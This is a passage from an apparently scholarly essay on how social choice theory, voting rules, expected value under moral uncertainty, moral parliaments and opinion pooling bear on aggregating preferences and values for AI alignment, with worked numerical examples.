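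Noisy choices help a little, since people who are nearly indifferent pick almost at random and so reveal that they care less. Halpern and colleagues measure the remaining problem by "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average rating to the average rating a method achieves. Let $\eta$ be how reliably people pick the response they rate higher. When $\eta$ is large, the distortion of standard reward learning, without the penalty for moving away from the original model, is at least about $\eta$ and at most of order $\eta^2$. No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee less than about $\eta/2$. Under mild assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons would let a developer distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences.

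Nash learning from human feedback achieves the $\eta/2$ bound. It uses no reward score and looks for a policy (a way of choosing responses) that does at least as well as any other policy when people compare their outputs. For a single prompt and no penalty, the result is a "maximal lottery", which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes as an alternative to Borda. The lottery always picks the response that beats every other head to head, if there is one, and randomizes if there is a cycle instead.

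For the 23 voters, the lottery picks B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C with 1/11. C, the least likely pick, is the option that the Borda rule ranks first. Exact copies of an option do not affect the lottery in the way they affect Borda scores, although near-copies still can. Two users who ask the same question may get different answers, but language models already respond with some randomness. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varying the answers may even be fairer on controversial questions, where any single answer leaves something out.

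### Error about a shared truth, or a difference in values

Dietrich and List derive Arrow's theorem by treating a preference as a belief that one option is better, but many people would say that a preference is more like a desire. They note this ambiguity and reply that the propositions can describe what the group should prefer, with each person's set containing the propositions they want to be true. The theorem holds on either reading, but which reading is right matters a great deal for RLHF.

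Suppose annotators are checking which of two summaries is accurate. The question has a correct answer, so if they disagree, some of them are wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to such cases. If each person is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote among 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and one among 101 people about 98%.

Dietrich and List generalize this in Theorem 4 of their 2026 paper to several questions with many possible answers. They assume that people judge independently given the truth, are equally reliable, and each have a less than 50% chance of overestimating and a less than 50% chance of underestimating. The median then becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its probability of being exactly right approaches 1. The group's answers also become ever less likely to contradict each other, because the true answers are consistent.

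They call these assumptions very unrealistic. People share evidence, talk to each other and are misled by the same cues. Theorem 5 therefore builds on work by Dietrich and Spiekermann, who proved a version for yes/no questions in 2013. It includes all these shared influences in the description of the situation, and assumes that people judge independently once the situation is fixed. People need only *tend* to be competent. This means that a situation that makes them reliable to a given degree must be at least as likely as one that makes them unreliable to the same degree. Larger groups are still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy stays below 1 unless people are competent in every situation.

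Dietrich and List do not apply this to annotators, but the extension is simple. Suppose that on 80% of prompts each annotator has a 70% chance of spotting the accurate summary. On the other 20%, the wrong summary is fluent and confident, and the chance drops to 30%. A single annotator is right 62% of the time and a majority of 11 about 75%. Adding more annotators cannot raise this above 80%, because the majority of a large group will almost always pick the wrong summary on the misleading prompts. Giving annotators a way to check the source might help on those prompts, but adding more people with the same blind spot would not.

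Now suppose the annotators disagree about whether bluntness is better than tact because their values differ. A larger sample estimates the 60–40 split more precisely, but there is no correct answer for the majority to approach. Dietrich and List explicitly assume an independent fact of the matter. Someone who believes in moral facts could still apply the theorems to values, but would have to argue that people tend to judge those facts competently and that a shared upbringing or culture doesn't mislead most people in the same direction.

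The Bradley–Terry model fits the first case better. If all choices reflect one true score plus independent noise of the assumed form, the fitted scores recover the true ranking with enough data, and removing A cannot reverse the order of B and C. Independence becomes a problem when voters actually want different things. Feedback on a single response often mixes the two cases, since an annotator may dislike both its tone and its facts. Asking about accuracy and tone separately would at least let a developer treat the answers differently.

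### Does aggregation only relocate the moral choices?

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers can't avoid ethical decisions by having an AI system follow society's views, because society has no single aggregate view. Somebody must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

Each decision can change the result. Studies of how much people discount the future have produced annual rates from −6% to infinity, partly because they used different methods. An AI system might value future generations a great deal or not at all, depending on the method its designers chose. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it most, so a vocal minority taught it to be obscene.

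Baum also finds a tension between two reasons for consulting the public. One is that people deserve a say in decisions that affect them. The other is that crowds reach better answers, but this assumes a standard for "better" that does not come from the crowd. The jury theorems also assume such a standard.

Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik share this view and add that relocating the moral choices often hides them inside a learned model. They also doubt that aggregation is always appropriate. For example, someone who objects to nudity may want their own phone to block it, whatever other users think.

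The 23-voter example supports the objection, since whoever chooses among the three rules also chooses the winner. But it does not count against Conitzer and colleagues' main recommendation, because they present the choice of participants, format and rule as open questions. Developers who ignore social choice theory still aggregate preferences, usually with something close to the Borda rule and without defending that choice.

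Defenders can also say that it is sometimes better for developers to choose a rule than an answer. A developer who picks a rule before seeing the votes has less room to favour a particular answer, and outsiders can test the rule for sensitivity to paraphrases or strategic voting. Seth Baum allows for a weaker version of the procedural argument, in which social choice reduces how far designers impose their own views. He also acknowledges that designers who build an ethical theory directly into a system face similar questions, such as whether future generations count. Baum and Slavkovik want the assumptions behind social aggregation to be explicit and open to challenge, but they do not reject it. Conitzer and colleagues ask for something similar.

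## Deciding between moral views, and what this means for moral parliaments

A designer who builds moral theories into an AI system, instead of polling the public, still has to combine conflicting views, because few people are certain which theory is right. The "Napalm Girl" example uses a weighted sum to maximise expected value across theories, an approach Dietrich and Jabarian call Expectationalism. They noticed that "maximise expected value" is ambiguous when the facts are uncertain too.

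### Expected value of what?

*Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2019) models uncertainty about outcomes and uncertainty about values together. An option $a$ is a lottery that leads to outcome $x$ with probability $a(x)$. A valuation $v$ assigns a number to every option and outcome. One valuation might be utilitarian and another egalitarian, or two might differ only in how much they discount the future. The decision-maker has credence $Pr(v)$ in each valuation, so the probability that $a$ leads to $x$ and that $v$ is the correct standard is $a(x)Pr(v)$.

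Their main example has two options, which we can picture as health policies. Option 1 is compulsory vaccination with fully known effects. It is worth 4 under valuation $v$ and 0 under valuation $v'$, and the authority has credence ½ in each. Option 2 is a drug that works half the time. Under both valuations, success is worth 4 and failure 0. Each option therefore has an even chance of being worth 4 or 0, but the uncertainty is about ethics in option 1 and about the drug in option 2. Both valuations are also risk-averse, so an even gamble between 4 and 0 is worth only 1 under either.

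Standard Expectationalism, the version that earlier writers took for granted, averages the value of the option itself:

$$EV_{\text{stan}}(a)=\sum_{v}Pr(v)\,v(a)$$

Option 1 scores ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. Option 2 is a gamble worth 1 on both valuations, so it scores 1.

Ex-Post Expectationalism averages the value of the final outcome:

$$EV_{\text{post}}(a)=\sum_{x,v}a(x)\,Pr(v)\,v(x)$$

Both options now score 2, because the valuations apply only to settled outcomes and their dislike of gambles never comes into play.

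The other two versions apply valuations to gambles over value itself. Let $p_a$ be the list of value levels that option $a$ might produce, with their probabilities, given all the uncertainty about facts and ethics. Then $v(p_a)$ is the value that $v$ gives to an ordinary gamble with the same odds. Ex-Ante Expectationalism averages these:

$$EV_{\text{ante}}(a)=\sum_{v}Pr(v)\,v(p_a)$$

Both options offer 4 or 0 with equal probability, so both score 1.

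Reverse Expectationalism settles the outcome but leaves the ethics open. If $p_x$ is the corresponding list for a known outcome $x$, then

$$EV_{\text{rev}}(a)=\sum_{x,v}a(x)\,Pr(v)\,v(p_x)$$

The outcome of option 1 is still worth 4 or 0 with equal probability, so it scores 1. The outcome of option 2 is worth either exactly 4 or exactly 0, so it scores 2.

| | Standard | Ex-Post | Ex-Ante | Reverse |
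|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 (ethics uncertain) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 2 (facts uncertain) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Risk penalised | factual | none | both | ethical |

Standard Expectationalism ranks vaccination higher, Reverse ranks the drug higher, and the other two rank them equally. These four are only the most prominent versions, because any other way of specifying which information to settle before averaging produces another.

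Dietrich and Jabarian don't choose between them, but they give a consideration in favor of Ex-Ante. The authority in the example is certain that risk-aversion is correct, so it would need a reason to be cautious about whether the drug works but not about whether the vaccination is right. Dietrich and Jabarian call deferring to one's own beliefs about risk "risk-impartiality" and consider it a natural default. Ex-Ante does make the calculation somewhat strange, since it uses $v$ to evaluate a gamble that includes the possibility that $v$ is wrong.

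All the versions agree if and only if the decision-maker is certain that value is "von Neumann–Morgenstern", meaning that a gamble is worth the average of what its outcomes are worth. An even chance of 4 or 0 is then worth 2, and every score in the table would be 2. Anyone with any doubt about this has to choose a version, although the choice may not matter much. For example, if the authority had 99% credence in a valuation that puts the drug at 2 and 1% in one that puts it at 1, Standard Expectationalism would give 1.99 and Ex-Post 2.

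### What the model takes for granted

Dietrich and Jabarian assume Expectationalism and ask how to state it. They also assume that each valuation measures value on a meaningful scale and that the scales are comparable. They call these assumptions strong and debatable, and don't try to justify them. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord do argue for maximising expected value in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), but only for cases where values are measurable and comparable in this way.

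Côté (2023) argues in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* that, on reasonable and very minimal definitions of a moral theory, the expected value of an option across theories is undefined. This value always exists in Dietrich and Jabarian's model because they assume a finite set of valuations, each of which gives every option a number. The dispute is therefore about whether real moral theories fit these assumptions. Côté also argues that any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results, so switching from averaging to voting or bargaining would not escape his criticism.

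### How the choice of contexts sets an AI system's attitude to risk

Written out with $c$ for the context, the formula that Baum and Slavkovik give for machines is

$$u(a)=\sum_{c,v}Pr(c,v)\,v(a,c)$$

A context might be a single label, such as "news article about chemical weapons", or a detailed description of the situation. Baum and Slavkovik do not discuss how this level of detail affects the result, but comparing their formula with Dietrich and Jabarian's theories shows that it determines which version of Expectationalism the formula follows.

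Suppose a platform can keep or remove a distressing post. On each of two moral views, keeping it is worth 4 if no vulnerable person sees it and 0 if one does. The two cases are equally likely, and this gamble is worth 1 on both views because both are risk-averse. Removing the post is worth 1.5 for certain. If the context includes only the post's topic, keeping it scores 1, so the platform removes it. If the context also includes whether a vulnerable person will see it, keeping it scores ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, so the platform keeps it.

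Both calculations use the same facts, probabilities and moral views. When the contexts are coarse, the gamble is assessed using the moral views, as in Standard Expectationalism. When the contexts are detailed enough to settle the outcome, the formula becomes Ex-Post Expectationalism, which ignores risk. The second calculation goes against both moral views, which rank removal above keeping. A developer who adds detail to the contexts to make the system better informed might accidentally remove its caution. With either kind of context, the formula does not penalise risk that comes from moral uncertainty, so it cannot reproduce the Ex-Ante or Reverse versions.

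*Accounting for Context* arrives at a different violation of unanimity. Its example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right one. It has little computing power, so its predictions about the blockade are unreliable. The paper proposes lowering the credence in a theory wherever the theory depends on such predictions, with a separate adjustment for each action.

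The robot begins with credence 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level theory, which follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences elsewhere. Act utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, while the two-level theory scores them 4 and 3. Evaluating the left room takes calculation under both theories, so both lose credence in the same proportion and the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, the two-level theory uses a rule about saving lives, which needs little computation, so its weight rises to about 0.87. The left room's weighted score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the right room's is about 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot therefore chooses the right room, although both theories rank the left room higher.

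This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the overall ranking does too. *Accounting for Context* proves that a broad class of methods can violate the principle, and argues that these violations are a form of Simpson's paradox rather than a defect. In the best-known example of the paradox, women applying to Berkeley had higher admission rates than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people.

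The comparison with Berkeley explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the robot's choice. The departmental figures were the better guide to whether Berkeley's departments treated women unfairly, and they correspond here to the theories' unanimous verdict. A simpler way to handle poor predictions is to treat them as uncertainty about the facts. The robot would then revise its estimate of what each room is worth but keep the same credences in the theories for both rooms. With fixed credences, a weighted average of the theories' values can never reverse a unanimous ranking.

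### Moral parliaments

Expected value has another well-known problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose someone has 1% credence in a theory that values an option at −1,000, and 99% credence in a theory that values it at 5. The first theory contributes −10 to the total and the second only 4.95, so the improbable theory outweighs the probable one.

Bostrom (2009) proposed a moral parliament, an idea he developed with Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the decision-maker does what the parliament decides. Under ordinary majority rule, a theory with 51% of the seats would win every vote. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. He described the model as a kind of metaphor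 and as somewhat under-determined.

Bargaining can benefit both sides, as a constructed example shows. Theory A has 60 seats, theory B has 40, and they must settle two issues. Winning the first is worth 10 to A and 2 to B, and winning the second is worth 2 to A and 10 to B. Without a deal, A's delegates expect 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 and B's expect 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. If they trade votes so that each side wins the issue it cares about more, each gets 10.

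Maximising expected value gives the same result here, but only because of how the two theories' values are scaled. If we multiply all of A's values by ten, A's preferred option on the second issue scores 0.6 × 20 = 12 against 0.4 × 10 = 4 for B's, so A's preferred option is chosen on both issues. The bargain doesn't change, because A's delegates now compare 72 with 100 and still gain from the trade. Bargaining can therefore work without a common scale for different theories' values.

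In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) favour a version of the moral parliament based on proportional chances voting, in which an option with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning. They also treat the parliament as a general framework in which existing methods correspond to different rules of procedure. For example, letting the largest group of delegates decide everything amounts to following one's favourite theory.

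Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the bargaining precise in a 2019 working paper, using a solution from the mathematician John Nash. Let $d_v$ be what theory $v$ gets if negotiations fail. The parliament considers agreements that leave no theory worse off than this, and chooses the one that maximises

$$\prod_v\bigl(v(a)-d_v\bigr)^{Pr(v)}$$

Multiplying one theory's values by ten multiplies this product by the same factor for every agreement, so the choice stays the same. But someone has to specify what happens if the delegates reach no deal. If the fallback in the example is an ordinary majority vote, A can win both issues with its 60 seats and has no reason to trade. Someone also has to decide which issues are negotiated together, since delegates who settle one issue at a time have nothing to exchange.

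Because bargaining does not maximise expected value, Dietrich and Jabarian's theorem about when the versions agree does not constrain it. But delegates can still negotiate either before the facts are known, trading gambles, or afterwards, trading outcomes, and the results may differ. Dietrich and Jabarian note that the same dilemma affects other alternatives to expected value, such as choosing the option with the best worst case.

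Voting also works without comparable values, even for theories that only rank options. MacAskill argued in 2016 for treating theories as voters weighted by credence and using the Borda rule, which tends to avoid options that some theories rank very low. Christian Tarsney objected in 2019 that the Borda rule implicitly turns rankings into numbers, and that its result depends on how finely one divides the options. Reward models have a similar problem with near-copies of a response. Tarsney preferred a method based on head-to-head contests.

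Arrow's theorem applies to any such vote that must produce a complete ranking. If the delegates instead vote separately on linked yes/no questions, the parliament can contradict itself, just as a committee can. Bargaining over whole packages avoids both problems because it selects one package rather than assembling a collective view piece by piece.

### A parliament for self-driving cars

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, built a parliament from the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about whom a self-driving car with failing brakes should spare. They used responses from 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas, and counted how often each person's choices fitted each of six principles, three of them forms of utilitarianism and three duty-based or rights-based. They treated these scores as credences, averaged them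 across the population and allocated 100 seats in proportion. The delegates voted on each dilemma without bargaining, either by majority rule, by the Borda rule, or by letting the largest group decide.

With only two options per dilemma, the Borda rule differed from majority voting mainly because delegates could give zero points when their principle had no clear implication. The researchers thought it looked promising but did not claim a significant improvement. The results varied widely between dilemmas and depended on how they formulated the principles. They left out virtue ethics, for example, because it was too hard to formalise.

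The way they filled the seats is also open to objection, because saving the larger group usually fits all three forms of utilitarianism, so one choice can earn seats for three principles. Allocating seats by real credences in competing theories would avoid this. Those credences have to add up to 1, so splitting utilitarianism into three variants would divide its seats without adding to them.

Kuilman and colleagues cite Dietrich and Jabarian only for an analogy between not knowing which values are right and not knowing one's position in society. They don't use Dietrich and Jabarian's results on expected value, or Dietrich's work with List on pooling probabilities, which bears directly on how to allocate the parliament's seats.

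### Filling the seats from many people's credences

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, study how a group can combine its members' probabilities. They have expert committees in mind, but the mathematics is the same if the probabilities are credences in moral theories. They impose two conditions: independence, now applied to probabilities, and consensus preservation, which requires that if everyone is certain of something, so is the group. When the claims are connected closely enough, only linear pooling satisfies both:

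$$Pr(A)=w_1Pr_1(A)+\dots+w_nPr_n(A)$$

The weights $w_i$ are at least 0, add up to 1 and are the same for every claim. Three or more competing theories, exactly one of which is correct, are connected closely enough.

Similar conditions lead to dictatorship when people can answer only yes or no. In the example about dangerous information, majorities accepted p and r but rejected q, which was a contradiction. If we treat each yes as a probability of 1 and each no as 0, the averages are ⅔ for p, ⅔ for r and ⅓ for q, which are consistent. Averaging can reflect partial support for a view, which a yes/no verdict can't.

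This gives developers a good reason to average credences, but averaging discards some information. If half the public is certain of theory A and the other half of theory B, each theory gets 50 seats in the parliament. The result is the same if everyone is undecided between the two. A developer might want to treat a divided society differently from a hesitant one, but couldn't tell them apart from the seats alone.

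People can manipulate an average of credences, just as they can with numerical judgments. Suppose three people have credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in a theory, so the average is 0.5 and the theory gets 50 seats. If the first person reports 0 instead of 0.2, the average falls to about 0.43 and the theory loses seven seats.

In *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2023) prove that changing the rule would not solve the problem. When a group assigns probabilities to more than a single claim and its negation, no rule can be non-manipulable, consensus-preserving and non-dictatorial. As with judgments, a non-manipulable rule must satisfy independence and reinforcement monotonicity. The only rules that satisfy independence and preserve consensus are linear pooling rules, which take a weighted average of people's probabilities. Unless one person has all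 the weight, which makes the rule a dictatorship, these averages violate reinforcement monotonicity because they shift when someone adopts the group's probability. For example, if the first person moves from 0.2 to the group's 0.5, the average rises to 0.6.

With only two competing theories, using the median credence prevents manipulation. If three people have credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in one theory, the median is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 if the first person reports 0 instead. With three theories, the medians may not add up to 1. If three people each have credence 0.8 in a different theory and 0.1 in the other two, every median is 0.1 and the parliament fills only 30 of its 100 seats. Scaling the medians up to add to 1 fills the other seats, but the theorem implies that people can then manipulate the result again.

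Dietrich and List also describe a partial solution, a premise-based rule that takes the median of people's probabilities for each of a few basic claims and stipulates that the claims are independent. For example, a developer could ask separately whether animal suffering matters and whether intentions matter, instead of asking about whole theories. Nobody could then manipulate the collective probabilities of the basic claims, but people could still manipulate the probabilities derived from them. The stipulation is also questionable, since the belief that only suffering matters bears on both questions.

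The seriousness of the threat depends on how many people misreport their views and how organised they are. Dietrich and List point out that a manipulator needs to know roughly what others will report, work out how to exploit it, and be willing to misrepresent their own view. In a survey of 1,000 people with equal weights, one person who reports 0 instead of 0.2 shifts the average by 0.0002, far less than one seat. A campaign that persuaded 100 people to do the same would move two seats.
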